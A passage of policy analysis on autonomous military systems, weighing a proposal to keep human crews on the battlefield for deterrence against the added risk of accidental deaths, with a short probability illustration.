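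The remaining proposal is to put people back in danger. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would require a significant human presence on the battlefield, partly so that starting a war still means risking soldiers' lives. RAND's finding about crewed forces gives some support to the idea that such a presence deters attacks. If A put sailors on its patrol ships, B might stop sinking them, and A would show more resolve by keeping them there. But the evidence from past tripwire forces is mixed, and a government that bought machines to protect its sailors would have to explain why it was sending them back. A stray missile would also be more likely to kill someone. If the daily risk of an accidental death rose from 2 to 5 percent, the chance of at least one within a week would rise from 13 to 30 percent.
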